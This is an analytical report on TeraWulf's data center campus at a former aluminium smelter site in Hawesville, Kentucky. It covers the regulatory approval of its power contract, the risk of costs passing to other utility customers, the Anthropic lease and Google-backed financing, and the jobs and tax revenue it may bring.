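The attorney general asked Big Rivers to list the contract's benefits and risks and to provide any analysis it had done before signing. Big Rivers said its due diligence consisted of negotiating terms that put the risks on TeraWulf. It had also calculated seven versions of TeraWulf's bill, combining capacity prices from the previous three years with past or forecast energy prices. Those calculations estimated what TeraWulf would pay, but not how the campus might affect other customers' costs.

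Big Rivers also relied on a clause in the contract about the parties' intent. The clause makes the campus responsible for all market risks and for the cost of obtaining and delivering its power, and it rules out any direct or indirect subsidy from the cooperatives. It would help Big Rivers in a dispute over an unclear charge, but it applies only to the companies that signed the contract, so it cannot make TeraWulf pay a cost that MISO bills to another utility.

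The staff asked more demanding questions, in two rounds, about winter storms, collateral, early termination, coolant leaks and the environmental studies. The attorney general asked one round of questions, and no party filed testimony.

On July 28, the morning after residents spoke in Lewisport, Big Rivers filed a joint motion for a decision on the existing record. The case therefore rested mainly on sworn written answers from Big Rivers and TeraWulf officials, and no lawyer cross-examined them. The staff held another informal conference on August 11, where they asked TeraWulf for its noise study, according to Cohn.

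### The governor's executive order

On August 5, TeraWulf's chief executive, Paul Prager, told investors that Kentucky was becoming more attractive to tenants, partly because of "constructive engagement" by state, utility and local stakeholders (WKMS, *With more data centers on the horizon, communities worry*, 2026). The next day, Beshear issued Executive Order 2026-494.

The order directs data center operators to pay for their own electricity and their fair share of state and local taxes, protect air and water, and engage constructively with communities, according to WEKU's *KY utility regulator OKs electricity contract for TeraWulf's Hancock County data center* (2026). Developers must also send the Kentucky Energy and Environment Cabinet, the state's environmental regulator, an energy plan explaining where the power will come from and how they will protect households from its costs.

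The order's legal force is uncertain. In *A data center developer says it is committing to Beshear's data center requirements*, Niemeyer (2026) reported that some experts doubted the order had much legal "teeth" without state data center laws behind it. A governor can direct the agencies under his control, but usually needs the legislature to create new duties and penalties for private companies. The order also could not replace the legal tests the Commission had to apply, because those come from statute.

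TeraWulf (2026) submitted its energy plan on August 14 and sent the Commission a copy. The company concluded that the contract and the evidence in the case "meet or exceed" all of the order's requirements and that the contract needed no changes. Much of the plan's section on protecting customers consists of quoted answers that Big Rivers had given the attorney general in June.

Most of TeraWulf's other commitments also restated existing duties or plans. It promised to pay all applicable taxes, which the law already required. It listed environmental permits it had obtained or intended to seek, and past and planned community relations events. The plan was useful to the public mainly because it put the contract, the February slides and these commitments in one document.

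TeraWulf's answer on long-term supply was less complete. It wrote that buying from MISO's market would meet the campus's needs in the near, medium and long term without imposing costs on other customers, but it did not commit to adding any power plants to supply the campus. If demand in the region grows faster than supply, the campus can still buy electricity by paying more, but other buyers may have to pay more too.

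### The ruling of August 21

TeraWulf (2026) announced the approval and quoted the main conclusion of the Commission's 30-page order, which was that the contract had "adequate protections for existing customers", divided financial and operational risks appropriately, set fair, just and reasonable rates, and provided for adequate and reliable service.

The Commission based its finding on rates largely on the reasoning that TeraWulf would bear the costs of its own service by paying the market and delivery charges directly. This reasoning is persuasive for the energy, capacity and transmission that MISO and Big Rivers bill to the campus, but it is not enough to establish whether the campus will raise costs that appear on other customers' bills.

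The Commission also found that the special terms did not give TeraWulf an unreasonable advantage or put other customers at an unreasonable disadvantage. TeraWulf avoids Big Rivers' fuel and environmental surcharges, but it pays for power from the market, and the surcharges would have made it pay a second time, for plants it does not use.

Niemeyer reported that the Commission pointed to protections against the financial risk of the data center using "substantially less" electricity than expected. The minimum payments protect the cooperatives in the early years, but TeraWulf can later reduce its contracted demand. The Commission was also satisfied with the credit protections and the safeguards for the reliability of other customers' power, although the contract does not require the cooperatives to cut power to the campus before they cut power to households.

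The Commission treated the economic benefits as additional support for its decision. It cited the reuse of an industrial site, the expected investment, at least 90 jobs and tens of millions of dollars for the utility. It also mentioned possible local tax revenue, which it called "not guaranteed". TeraWulf's announcement left out that warning and presented an expanded tax base as one of the benefits the Commission had recognized.

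The Commission reviewed the residents' comments for and against the project. It responded to their environmental concerns mainly by requiring TeraWulf to file the noise and air studies within 30 days of completing each one. It set no date for finishing the air study and no limit on noise.

The Commission did not change the contract's financial terms either. The staff had questioned the lack of an early termination penalty and whether two months of collateral was enough, but the Commission authorized the cooperatives to carry out the contract as written. Any amendment will need the Commission's approval, so the parties cannot lower the adders or weaken the collateral requirement on their own.

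### How costs could reach other customers

On August 7, two weeks before the ruling, Byron Gary, a lawyer at the environmental legal group Kentucky Resources Council, raised a problem that the pass-through did not solve. In a comment also written on behalf of the nonprofit Kentuckians for the Commonwealth, he said that neither TeraWulf nor Big Rivers had done an "independent" economic analysis. According to Niemeyer, he asked the Commission to examine whether other customers would pay for regional transmission upgrades the project required. Gary took no position on whether the Commission should approve the contract.

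#### Regional transmission

TeraWulf must pay in full for upgrades that Big Rivers makes specifically to serve the campus. This is better for Big Rivers' other customers than the earlier terms for the Blockware cryptocurrency mine in Paducah. The Commission approved $12.7 million of transmission upgrades for that mine and let Big Rivers spread the cost among its other customers, according to Earthjustice's *Kentucky Rejects Controversial Subsidies for Cryptomining Company*.

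MISO plans large regional lines to serve many utilities and divides their cost among the utilities' customers under FERC-approved rules. The Hawesville contract passes on two of these charges, Schedule 26 and Schedule 26A. Schedule 26A spreads the cost of major regional lines according to how much electricity customers use.

Suppose a new line costs $100 million a year and the campus uses 1% of the electricity in the area that pays for it. The campus would pay $1 million and other customers would pay $99 million. If MISO would have built the line anyway, the campus would save other customers $1 million. But if MISO built it only because of new data centers, other customers would pay nearly all of a cost they did not cause.

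MISO's long-range transmission plan for the Midwest includes 24 projects costing $21.8 billion, and five states have asked FERC to undo the projects' approval, RTO Insider reported. Gary's concern applies to future lines rather than these, because MISO approved the plan before TeraWulf bought the Hawesville site. The campus did not cause the plan's costs and will help pay them.

The Hawesville data center is less likely to need such lines than one built on an empty field, because the site's circuits have already carried a load of this size for the smelter. But the Coleman power plant next door has closed, and in 2013 MISO could guarantee the smelter only 338 MW without it. The grid has changed since then, so that limit may no longer apply. The contract still requires the parties to obtain any MISO approvals they need for the full load.

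Big Rivers had argued in June that the contract "eliminates cost shifting" because the campus pays for its own upgrades, its transmission service and MISO's charges. The docket lists no later reply from Big Rivers to Gary's comment. The Commission used the same reasoning to find that TeraWulf would bear the costs attributable to its service. That reasoning covers the campus's share of a regional line, but does not show that the share will match the cost the campus creates.

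The Commission could not have changed MISO's rules for dividing those costs. It could have asked for a study of likely upgrades before approving the contract, or considered whether to raise the adders to compensate Big Rivers' other customers. Customers of other utilities would have needed help from FERC.

Kentucky has had trouble getting that help. In a separate case, the Commission and the attorney general complained to FERC about how the utility company AEP divides the cost of some transmission projects among its utilities, including Kentucky Power. FERC dismissed the complaint because they had not shown that the arrangement was unjust or unreasonable. Angie Hatton, who chairs the Commission, told the Kentucky Lantern that it would seek a rehearing because of "longstanding unfair transmission costs", The Levisa Lazer reported. The dispute involved another grid region, but it shows that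 the Commission considered shared transmission costs a threat to Kentucky customers.

#### Wholesale prices

The campus could also raise the price of power for other buyers. The most expensive plant that MISO needs in a given hour generally sets the price. If a plant charging $40 per MWh would set the price without the campus, but the added demand requires one that charges $41, other buyers at that location pay $41 too. The contract makes TeraWulf pay the higher price for its own electricity, but doesn't make it cover the extra dollar per MWh that those buyers pay.

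The campus at full load would add about 0.6% to demand across MISO, which averages roughly 75,000 MW. If that raised the average price by 10 cents per MWh, other buyers would pay about $66 million more a year, over twice what the two cooperatives expect from the adders and transmission payments together. The 10-cent figure is only an illustration, since neither Big Rivers nor TeraWulf published an estimate of the effect.

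Customers would not bear all of that increase. Many utilities own power plants, which earn more when market prices rise, and some pass those earnings on through lower bills. Big Rivers' plants give its members some of this protection. Customers are most at risk when their utility buys much of its power at short-term market prices.

Capacity prices could rise in the same way, because the campus will add to demand in MISO's auction. A utility that buys 100 MW for the summer would pay $92,000 more for each $10 increase in the daily price per megawatt. One campus could have a small effect on the price when the region has plenty of power plants, but a much larger effect when supplies are tight.

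The smelter once had the same effect on prices. But the data campus's effect on other customers' future bills is the difference from what they would pay if the site stayed idle, unless another large user would have moved there instead.

Big Rivers told the attorney general that its net risk from energy and capacity costs was "effectively $0". That statement covers the power it buys for TeraWulf, apart from the risk of an unpaid bill. It doesn't cover the price of power for others, and neither do the Commission's findings on pass-through.

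Big Rivers' own members will still probably gain overall. If they used 4 million MWh a year and bought all of it at market prices, an increase of 10 cents per MWh would cost them $400,000 a year. Big Rivers expects more than $25 million a year from the campus. Market prices would have to rise by more than $6 per MWh to offset that income, and one campus of this size is unlikely to raise them that much. Customers of other utilities in the region may pay slightly more and receive none of the money.

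Regulators could address the price effect more directly by making data centers pay for new power plants. RTO Insider reported that the White House and state governors called for a special auction in PJM, a neighboring grid region, for $15 billion of new generation at data centers' expense. The Hawesville contract has no such requirement.

### Rehearing, appeals and remaining approvals

Under Kentucky law, a party has 20 days to ask the Commission for a rehearing and 30 days to challenge its order in court. Gary was not a party, and the three companies that signed the contract had no reason to challenge its approval, so in practice only the attorney general was likely to do so.

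The docket showed no rehearing request as of November 23, although the Commission keeps a separate file for correspondence after a case closes. There is no sign of a court appeal either. TeraWulf therefore probably had the non-appealable order it wanted by late September, two months after its target date for a ruling.

The contract also needs the approval of MISO and the Rural Utilities Service, unless all the parties agree to waive it. TeraWulf's announcement in August mentioned neither approval, and it is unclear whether the parties have obtained or waived them. FERC does not have to approve the retail rates, which are the state's responsibility.

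Five days after its ruling, the Commission opened a wider investigation into the cost of electricity and natural gas in Kentucky. It will examine why those costs are rising and what the Commission, utilities and lawmakers could do about it, according to Kentucky Resources Council's *Kentucky Public Service Commission Opens Investigation into Utility Affordability* (2026). The advocacy groups that requested the investigation in June wanted it to cover the potential costs of data centers. The Commission asked for initial comments by the end of September and plans a technical conference in 2027, News From The States reported.

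## The Anthropic lease, construction and financing, July to December 2026

In February, TeraWulf told investors to expect a major customer at Hawesville by about the end of June. On July 6, it announced that Anthropic had leased all 401 MW of the campus's computing capacity for 20 years at a total rent of about $19 billion. TeraWulf planned to open the first part in the second half of 2027 and the rest by early 2028.

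The same day, TeraWulf agreed to sell its 50.1% share of a smaller data center in Abernathy, Texas, to a group led by its partner there, the AI cloud company Fluidstack. Data Center Frontier's *TeraWulf’s $19B Anthropic Lease Puts Its Brownfield AI Strategy to the Test* described the two deals as trading a jointly controlled project for a direct relationship with a leading AI developer. The sale should bring in about $530 million. But TeraWulf has no partner to share cost overruns at Hawesville, because Century's 6.8% stake does not require it to contribute money.

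### What Anthropic will pay

The lease's $19 billion over 20 years averages $950 million a year, or about $197 a month per kilowatt of computing capacity. The rent probably starts lower and rises. In its second-quarter results, TeraWulf (2026) put the total at up to $33 billion if Anthropic uses both of its five-year extension options. The ten extra years would bring in up to $14 billion, or $1.4 billion a year, nearly 50% more than the average for the first 20.

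A steady increase of about 2.7% a year would produce both totals. In that case, Anthropic would pay about $730 million in its first full year, or $152 per kilowatt per month, and about $1.2 billion in the twentieth. These are estimates, because the extension years could follow a different formula.

The rent pays for the use of the buildings, including their cooling and power equipment, but not for the computers. TeraWulf expects Anthropic to spend $10 billion or more on the computers, or about $25 million per megawatt, which is more than twice what the buildings cost.

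It is less clear who will end up paying for electricity. Justified DataPower is the utilities' customer, but landlords of large data centers usually pass the cost of power on to the tenant. TeraWulf has good reason to want that here, because the price changes every hour and a $230 million power bill would take almost a third of the first year's rent. The table assumes Anthropic pays the power bill.

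| Cost to Anthropic | Per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | $950 million | Average over 20 years |
| Electricity | $230 million | Implied by TeraWulf's school tax estimate |
| Computers | $2 billion or more | $10 billion of equipment that lasts five years |
| Total | about $3.2 billion | |

On these assumptions, rent is less than a third of the total. Once Anthropic has filled the buildings with computers, leaving the computers idle would waste far more money than it would save in rent. Anthropic therefore has a strong reason to keep paying rent as long as it can use or sell the computing.

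TeraWulf's chief executive, Paul Prager, said the lease also "creates a framework for future expansion". At full load, the 401 MW use the whole grid connection, so a larger campus would need more power as well as more buildings.

### Fluor's contract and the schedule

On November 4, TeraWulf announced Fluor's engineering, procurement and construction contract for the three data center buildings. Because one company will design the buildings, buy the materials and do the work, it will be easier to establish who is responsible for a delay. How well the contract protects TeraWulf depends on whether Fluor agreed to a fixed price and what it owes if it finishes late. Neither term is public.

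Fluor is to hand over the buildings in stages from the end of 2027 to the second quarter of 2028, according to the Chinese technology report *锁定1276亿大单！谷歌出手担保，Anthropic算力提供方的巨型数据中心开建* (智东西, 2026). That is a little later than the "early 2028" TeraWulf gave in July, a date vague enough that the difference could be a few weeks or several months. A month's delay to the whole campus would postpone about $61 million of rent at the estimated first-year rate.

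If the last building opens in 2028, the campus would also miss TeraWulf's May target of 482 MW by the end of 2027. Paying for the unused capacity would matter far less than the lost rent, because the transmission charge and adders cost only about $2 million a month.

It is unclear how far the buildings had progressed by December. In August, crews were still demolishing the smelter, and TeraWulf's November announcement dealt with contracts and delivery dates. The new schedule allowed about 14 months from the signing of Fluor's contract to the completion of the first building.

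TeraWulf has built data centers before, but not on this scale. Lake Mariner, its main campus in New York, had 102 MW of computing capacity in service by early July, about a quarter the size of Hawesville, and another 336 MW under construction. TeraWulf said in August that it expected to complete the New York work within its published budget and schedule.

### Loans, shares and bonds

TeraWulf needed money for Hawesville long before the campus could earn rent. On March 13, a week before signing the power contract, it arranged a 364-day loan of up to $500 million, according to TeraWulf's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). This bridge loan was meant to last until the company could arrange long-term financing. The main interest rate was 2.75 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark based on overnight lending. TeraWulf also had to keep at least $100 million in cash or available credit.

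In April TeraWulf raised about $1.04 billion by selling 54.5 million new shares at $19 each. 智东西 reported that the company planned to use the money to repay bridge financing and to fund Hawesville, new sites and general expenses. In the first half of the year, TeraWulf also borrowed and repaid about $100 million of short-term debt, which was probably part of the March loan.

TeraWulf had to wait for the Commission to approve the power contract before raising long-term debt, because it did not expect to find affordable financing without that approval. On December 4 the Financial Times reported that TeraWulf was preparing to sell about $5 billion of bonds and add about $1 billion of its own equity. *TeraWulf Plans $5 Billion Bond Sale* (Faisal, 2026) summarized the story and noted that earlier reports had put the debt for the first phases at about $3.5 billion.

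TeraWulf put the bonds up for sale on December 7, with a total of roughly $5.25 billion and a five-year term, according to Ad Valorem's *The AI Debt Squeeze* (2026). The article is AI-generated and cites Bloomberg, so the exact amount is somewhat uncertain, but it is close to the Financial Times' figure. On December 8, Ad Valorem still listed the interest rate as something to watch for, and it is unclear whether investors had bought the bonds by then.

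The planned bonds are high-yield, or junk, bonds, which pay more interest because rating agencies consider them riskier than investment-grade debt. TeraWulf has sold such bonds before. In October 2025 it offered $3.2 billion of them for Lake Mariner and received orders for more than $10 billion, according to Bloomberg's *‘Google Backstop’ Adds New Twist to Data Center Financing Frenzy* (2025). Those bonds pay 7.75% a year, and Moody's and Fitch rated them two steps below investment grade.

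By December 2026 lenders had become more cautious. No company had sold AI-related junk bonds for two months, and Applied Digital, another data center developer, began offering $1.49 billion of them on the same day as TeraWulf. TeraWulf's shares had also fallen, from the $19 that buyers paid in April to $11.70 on November 4. Patrick Fleury, the company's chief financial officer, said early feedback from investors was positive and TeraWulf's first project bond yielded about 7%. He would not predict the interest rate on the new one.

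At 7.75%, interest on $5.25 billion would be about $407 million a year. Each extra percentage point would add $52.5 million. The estimated first-year rent of $730 million would cover the interest almost twice, leaving about $320 million for operating costs and repayment.

The rent is enough to pay the interest but not to pay off the bonds in five years. If Anthropic pays full rent from mid-2028, TeraWulf will have collected about $2.6 billion by the end of 2031, when the bonds would come due. Interest over the same period would cost $1.4 billion. Even with no operating costs, the remaining $1.2 billion would repay less than a quarter of the debt. TeraWulf will almost certainly have to borrow again to replace the bonds, at the interest rates of the time. It could offer lenders the rest of the lease, more than 16 years, as security.

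### Why a $4 billion campus needs $6 billion

TeraWulf's published cost estimates for Hawesville rose only moderately during 2026. In August, *TeraWulf Energy Plan Attachments* repeated the June estimate for the buildings and permanent site infrastructure. By November the company estimated development costs at $4.0 billion to $4.5 billion (Moadel, 2026, *TeraWulf Falls 4% Despite Google Backstop for $19 Billion Anthropic Leases*). In December it wanted to raise much more than that.

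| Date in 2026 | Amount | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| June and August | $3.5 billion to $4.0 billion | Estimated cost of buildings and permanent infrastructure |
| November 4 | $4.0 billion to $4.5 billion | Estimated development cost |
| December 4 | about $6 billion | Planned bonds and equity |
| December 7 | about $6.25 billion | Bonds offered for sale, plus planned equity |

The November estimate works out to $10.0 million to $11.2 million per megawatt, up from the $9.5 million to $10.0 million TeraWulf assumed earlier. A third building may account for some of the increase, because each building needs its own walls, roof and cooling system. Seattle DJC's headline about the Fluor contract also called Hawesville a $4 billion campus.

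That leaves a gap of about $1.75 billion to $2.25 billion between the November estimate and the $6.25 billion. Some of the gap is probably not construction cost. TeraWulf must pay interest from the day it sells the bonds, and 18 months at 7.75% would cost about $610 million, less any earnings on unspent cash. If the banks charged 2% for arranging the sale, their fees would add $105 million. The $6.25 billion might also include the $200 million TeraWulf paid Century for the site.

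Together, these items would explain about $900 million. The remaining $800 million to $1.3 billion could include a reserve for unexpected costs, a fund for later interest payments or repayment of money TeraWulf has already spent. Construction may also have become more expensive since November. Faisal said the money would pay for the three buildings and their power infrastructure, which fits higher construction costs, but a short news summary might not separate building costs from interest and reserves. The bond documents should give the details. Until they are public, the $6 billion is a better measure of how much TeraWulf wants to raise than of what the campus will cost.

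### Google's promise to pay the rent

Lenders to a data center depend on its rent, so they look closely at the tenant's credit. Anthropic is a young company without the strong rating that lenders want for a 20-year lease. In July, TeraWulf wrote only that it expected "an investment-grade credit" to support the rent. On November 4 it announced that Google, which is also an investor in Anthropic, would provide the support.

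Google signed three credit support agreements covering the leases for the three buildings. Each takes effect only after Anthropic's lease has begun on the last data hall, or computer room, that the agreement covers. TeraWulf and its lenders therefore bear the construction risk, as Moadel pointed out. This may be why TeraWulf has to sell high-yield bonds even though Google is backing its tenant.

According to Faisal, Google's guarantee ends once Anthropic has held a strong investment-grade rating for three months, which TeraWulf expects in 2028. If the last building opens in the second quarter of that year, Google might guarantee the rent on that building for only a few months. The bonds would run until late 2031, so on TeraWulf's schedule bondholders would have no guarantee from Google for most of the term.

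Google's support would last longer if Anthropic took longer to earn an investment-grade rating. The investment firm Blackstone has told investors that Anthropic may not earn one immediately after its stock market debut. It is unclear whether Google agreed to cover all of the rent or only up to a limit, or whether its promise would take effect again if Anthropic earned the rating and later lost it.

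Google gave similar support at Lake Mariner, where Fluidstack is the tenant. In return it received warrants to buy about 14% of TeraWulf at a set price close to zero. That stake was worth roughly $800 million at the company's market value in early November. For Hawesville, Anthropic and TeraWulf will instead pay Google for the guarantee, so TeraWulf's shareholders won't have to give up another part of the company. The size of the payments is not public.

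Google's support for Lake Mariner also depends on construction. When TeraWulf finished a building there in July 2026, it met the conditions for $600 million of that support to take effect. No tenant default has yet tested the arrangement.

### The worry about stranded data centers

In October some analysts described TeraWulf's unfinished data centers as stranded assets, meaning property that loses its use before the owner has recovered its cost. AI companies might need less computing than they have ordered, or developers might finish buildings too late for their tenants. A building designed to power and cool thousands of AI computers is also hard to use for anything else.

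Prager rejected the description, arguing that most critics had reversed the order in which a project comes together, according to Moadel (2026) in *TeraWulf Jumps 7% as CEO Pushes Back on Stranded Data Center Fears*. TeraWulf had said in August that it first secures land and power, then signs a tenant with credit support, and matches its spending to that demand and the available financing. A company that works this way should not end up with a finished data center that nobody wants.

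Hawesville mostly fits that description. TeraWulf signed Anthropic as a tenant four months before it hired Fluor to construct the buildings. But the company had spent $200 million on the site and signed a 15-year power contract before it had a tenant, and it began demolition before it had long-term financing. If Anthropic had not signed, TeraWulf could have lost part of that money, though far less than the cost of a finished campus.

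Prager's argument is weaker for problems that arise after a lease is signed. A tenant can fail in the fifth year of a 20-year lease, and a late building can give it a reason to leave. By December, investors had more reason to worry about losing a tenant. On the day TeraWulf offered its bonds, Bloomberg Intelligence cut its forecast of spending from 2027 to 2030 by "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting out AI computing, from $1.27 trillion to $754.8 billion, Ad Valorem reported. The cut was partly because of delays in power supply and permits, which make a site with a working grid connection more valuable. But lower spending would also leave fewer companies able to take over Anthropic's space.

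### If Anthropic stopped paying

Anthropic is unlikely to run out of money soon. It raised about $81 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, more than four times the total rent for the 20-year Hawesville lease. But it has many other expenses, and the lease is long for such a young industry, so the money does not guarantee that Anthropic will still be paying rent in the 2040s.

If Anthropic defaulted before its lease had begun on the last data hall in a building, Google would owe nothing for that building, and TeraWulf would have to find another tenant while still paying for construction. Google would pay if the default came after that but before Anthropic had held its rating for three months. If Anthropic defaulted years later, TeraWulf would again have to find a replacement by itself.

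If a new tenant leased the full campus, TeraWulf could cover $407 million of yearly interest with a rent of about $85 per kilowatt a month, 57% below the average in Anthropic's lease, though it would need more to cover operating costs. If the campus were empty, TeraWulf would use up its reserves quickly.

If Anthropic left, its computers would probably go with it or to its creditors. A new tenant would then need perhaps $10 billion of equipment, which few companies can afford. The buildings might also need changes to their cooling and wiring to suit a different type of computer.

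### If TeraWulf ran out of money

TeraWulf's riskiest period is before the campus opens, when it will owe interest but collect no rent from Hawesville. At 7.75%, the new bonds would cost it about $102 million a quarter in interest. Its revenue from July to September was $76.2 million, according to *What TeraWulf (WULF) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Griffin, 2026), so it would have to pay the interest from the money it raises or from its savings.

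TeraWulf had about $3.0 billion of cash at the end of June, but its $7.9 billion of liabilities almost equaled its total assets. It had spent nearly $1.4 billion on property and equipment in six months and was still building at Lake Mariner in New York. The Abernathy sale would help, and the company should be able to manage a modest overrun at Hawesville. A long delay there combined with trouble at Lake Mariner could be much harder to survive.

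If the money ran out with the buildings half finished, lenders would probably want someone to complete them, because Anthropic would be ready to pay rent on a finished campus. But large leases often let a tenant withdraw if the building is too late, and it is unclear how long Anthropic agreed to wait.

Raylan Data, a TeraWulf subsidiary, took out the March bridge loan, and Justified DataPower, the site's owner, guaranteed it. After a default, the lenders could demand immediate repayment in full. If the new bonds have similar terms, the bondholders might take over the property after a default or force its sale to another developer.

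That could also disrupt the electricity supply, because Justified DataPower holds both the land and the power contract. A new owner would need to take over the contract or negotiate another one, and either could delay the project further. Billions of dollars of construction debt would also leave less for the cooperatives to recover beyond their collateral.

An unfinished campus would still have the five transmission circuits that made the smelter site worth $200 million to TeraWulf. If demand for AI computing was still strong, another developer might soon want it. But Anthropic or TeraWulf would be most likely to fail during a general decline in AI spending, when few other companies would want 401 MW in Hawesville. The site could then stand idle for years, as it did after the smelter closed.

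## Jobs and taxes: what the town lost and may gain

When the smelter closed in 2022, the Hawesville area lost more than 600 jobs and the county government lost at least $850,000 a year. TeraWulf expects to employ about 95 people at the finished campus and to pay more than $22 million in local taxes in its first full year. If both forecasts are right, far fewer people will work there than before, but schools and other public bodies will receive much more money from the site.

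### The lost jobs

Givens reported in *Century Aluminum will layoff 628, curtail operations up to a year* that Century planned to keep about 20 people to maintain the plant. The layoffs took place in August 2022. Roberts, the judge/executive, expected a "ripple effect" on the smaller businesses that supplied and serviced the smelter, but did not know how many there were.

Most of the smelter's workers lived outside Hancock County. In 2015, Century threatened to idle the plant because of low aluminum prices. Roberts's predecessor, Jack McCaslin, estimated then that about 200 of its 565 workers lived in the county and another 200 in neighboring Daviess County, according to WKU Public Radio's *Potential Idling of Hancock County Smelter Would Have Broad Economic Impact* (2015). If the proportions were the same in 2022, about 220 of the 628 employees lived in Hancock, or about 6% of the county's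 employed residents. That was a serious loss, but much smaller than if all the workers had lived there.

The county's tax revenue gives a rough idea of what the jobs paid. Hancock has a 1.6% occupational tax on wages earned in the county. If the $850,000 came entirely from this tax, the smelter's payroll was about $53 million a year, or $85,000 per worker. Mike Baker of the Hancock County Industrial Foundation put the revenue at nearly $1 million, according to AlCircle's *Century Aluminum shutdown to put Hawesville at revenue loss besides creating unemployment* (2022). That would imply almost $100,000 per worker. Average pay was probably lower than either figure, because some of the revenue may have come from property tax. Even so, one smelter job may well have paid more than the county's median household income, about $65,000 in 2024.

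The smelter jobs paid well but were insecure, as the 2015 layoffs showed. New Kentucky Home (2018), the state's economic development website, announced that a $116 million investment in the smelter would create more than 250 jobs, but the plant closed in 2022. Jobs at the data campus will depend on demand for AI computing rather than the price of aluminum, but that demand could also fall.

### The effect on public budgets

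The county government got through the closure without a financial crisis. The table uses figures from the Kentucky Auditor of Public Accounts' *Report of the Audit of the Hancock County Fiscal Court* for the year that ended in June 2025 and from the same office's audit for the year that ended in June 2023. The general fund pays for most county services.

| | Year to June 2023 | Year to June 2025 |
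|---|---|---|
| Tax receipts | $6.59 million | $6.20 million |
| Total receipts | $11.16 million | $11.78 million |
| General fund spending | $6.15 million | $8.54 million |
| General fund balance at year-end | $8.21 million | $7.09 million |

The lost $850,000 equals about 13% of the taxes the county collected in the first of these years. Both years came after the closure, so the table does not show the full fall in revenue. The county records taxes when it receives them, so the first year's figure probably still included some tax on wages Century paid before the August layoffs. That may explain part of the 6% fall in tax receipts over the next two years.

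The county's general fund collected $1.85 million more tax in the first year than its final budget forecast, according to The Hancock Clarion's *Hancock County Budgetary Comparison Schedules* (2025). This is weak evidence that the closure did little harm, because the forecast was probably low out of ordinary caution. Roberts had to propose that budget by May 1, 2022, more than seven weeks before Century announced the shutdown.

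The county also had savings, with enough in its general fund in June 2025 to pay for about ten months of spending. Federal pandemic aid had covered another $1.6 million of spending in the year after the closure. The general fund balance fell between 2023 and 2025, more because of higher spending than lower tax revenue.

The loss to the schools is harder to estimate. The school district has a 3% tax on utility bills, which would have come to $6.2 million on the $206 million the smelter spent on power in 2013. But Kentucky partially exempts manufacturers whose energy costs exceed 3% of their production costs, according to the Kentucky Department of Revenue. The smelter would have qualified easily, since power made up almost 40% of its costs.

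If the smelter paid the school tax only on energy costs up to that 3% threshold, it would have owed about $460,000 in 2013. The exemption would have saved Century more than $5 million a year, so the company had good reason to apply, but it is unclear whether it did. If Century had the exemption, nearly all of the $7 million a year that TeraWulf expects to pay under this tax would be new money for the schools. If Century paid the full tax, the campus would mostly replace revenue the schools had before 2022.

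### Construction jobs

TeraWulf expects the project to create 800 to 1,000 construction jobs, which it described in May as the peak number, so the average will be lower. The last of the three buildings is due in the second quarter of 2028, when most of these jobs will end.

At its peak, the construction workforce could equal a quarter of the county's employed residents, so many workers will have to come from elsewhere. They may spend much of their wages where they live, but they will still pay the county's occupational tax. If 900 people worked at the site for a full year and earned $70,000 each, the county would collect about $1 million, slightly more than it lost when the smelter closed. This revenue would last only as long as construction.

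### Permanent jobs

The Commission's staff asked for a list of the permanent jobs and the expected pay for each. Nazar Khan, TeraWulf's chief operating officer, answered under oath in June.

| Position | Jobs |
|---|---|
| Operators | 40 |
| Relief operators | 16 |
| Operations and maintenance technicians | 15 |
| IT technicians | 7 |
| Facilities staff | 5 |
| Security staff | 4 |
| Building supervisors | 2 |
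| Operations manager, maintenance coordinator, engineer, safety professional, site administrator and human resources representative | 6 |
| Total | 95 |

A data center runs day and night, so most of the staff will work in shifts. Filling one position around the clock takes about four full-time people, so the 40 regular operators could keep nine or ten on duty at any time across the three buildings, with relief operators covering holidays and sickness.

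Khan did not give the pay, writing only that salaries would be "aligned to market and industry standards". Most of the jobs on the list involve running and repairing electrical and cooling equipment, not programming. Electricians and mechanics from the smelter would already have some of the skills, though many former employees will have retired or found other work by the time the campus opens.

Anthropic will also have staff at the site. TeraWulf expects that Anthropic may need up to as many full-time workers as TeraWulf itself, which would bring the total to as many as 190, but it warned that the number varies between tenants. AlCircle's *Kentucky's former aluminium smelter and uranium plant find new role* reports around 200 permanent jobs, which is plausible only if Anthropic employs about as many people as TeraWulf.

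The next table compares the campus with the smelter. It assumes that the new jobs pay $85,000 (the upper estimate of smelter pay based on the county's $850,000) and that the same share of workers live in Hancock County as in 2015. The megawatt figures are based on the site's 482 MW grid connection.

| | Jobs | Jobs per MW | Workers living in Hancock | Occupational tax per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
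| Smelter in 2022 | 628 | 1.3 | about 220 | $850,000 |
| Campus, TeraWulf staff only | 95 | 0.2 | about 34 | $130,000 |
| Campus, with as many Anthropic staff | 190 | 0.4 | about 67 | $260,000 |

Even with the larger workforce, the campus would replace less than a third of the smelter's jobs. The county also cannot count on a second large employer using the same power connection, because the campus will need all of that power.

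A fairer comparison for today's residents may be with the idle site, which employed almost nobody. By that standard, even 95 jobs are a gain.

### Lake Mariner as a test of the forecasts

TeraWulf based its job forecasts mainly on Lake Mariner, its campus on the site of a former coal plant in Barker, New York. Khan told the attorney general that the company had filled more than 1,000 construction and other skilled roles there. Lake Mariner had about 438 MW of computing capacity finished or under construction in July, slightly more than the 401 MW planned for Hawesville.

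This makes the construction forecast for Hawesville believable. But "more than 1,000 roles" might count everyone who worked at Lake Mariner at some point, while the Hawesville forecast is for the number working at one time. If so, the peak in Kentucky could be lower.

Lake Mariner is a weaker test of the forecast for permanent jobs, because its own figure is also a forecast. TeraWulf expects more than 100 full-time workers there once all 438 MW of AI computing is running, but less than a quarter of that was in service by early July. It is unclear how many permanent employees Lake Mariner has now, or how many of them work for its tenant, Fluidstack.

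The two forecasts are at least consistent, since both come to a little over 0.2 TeraWulf jobs per megawatt of computing. A company has some reason to give a regulator a generous job estimate, but TeraWulf's list for Hawesville is detailed, and 95 people is a modest number for three large buildings that operate all the time.

### Local hiring and training

When the attorney general asked what assurances TeraWulf would give that local people would get the jobs, Khan replied that the company prioritized local and regional labor "to the extent practicable". He offered no minimum number of local workers and no penalty for hiring too few, although the *Put Hancock County First* petition had asked for clearly defined and enforceable job claims.

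TeraWulf began recruiting and training work early. It met with Owensboro Community & Technical College five days after buying the site, and four days later the two shared a draft curriculum in industrial, mechanical and electrical skills. The company agreed to sponsor the training, which the college is developing through a state workforce program. TeraWulf has not published the number of training places or promised to hire graduates.

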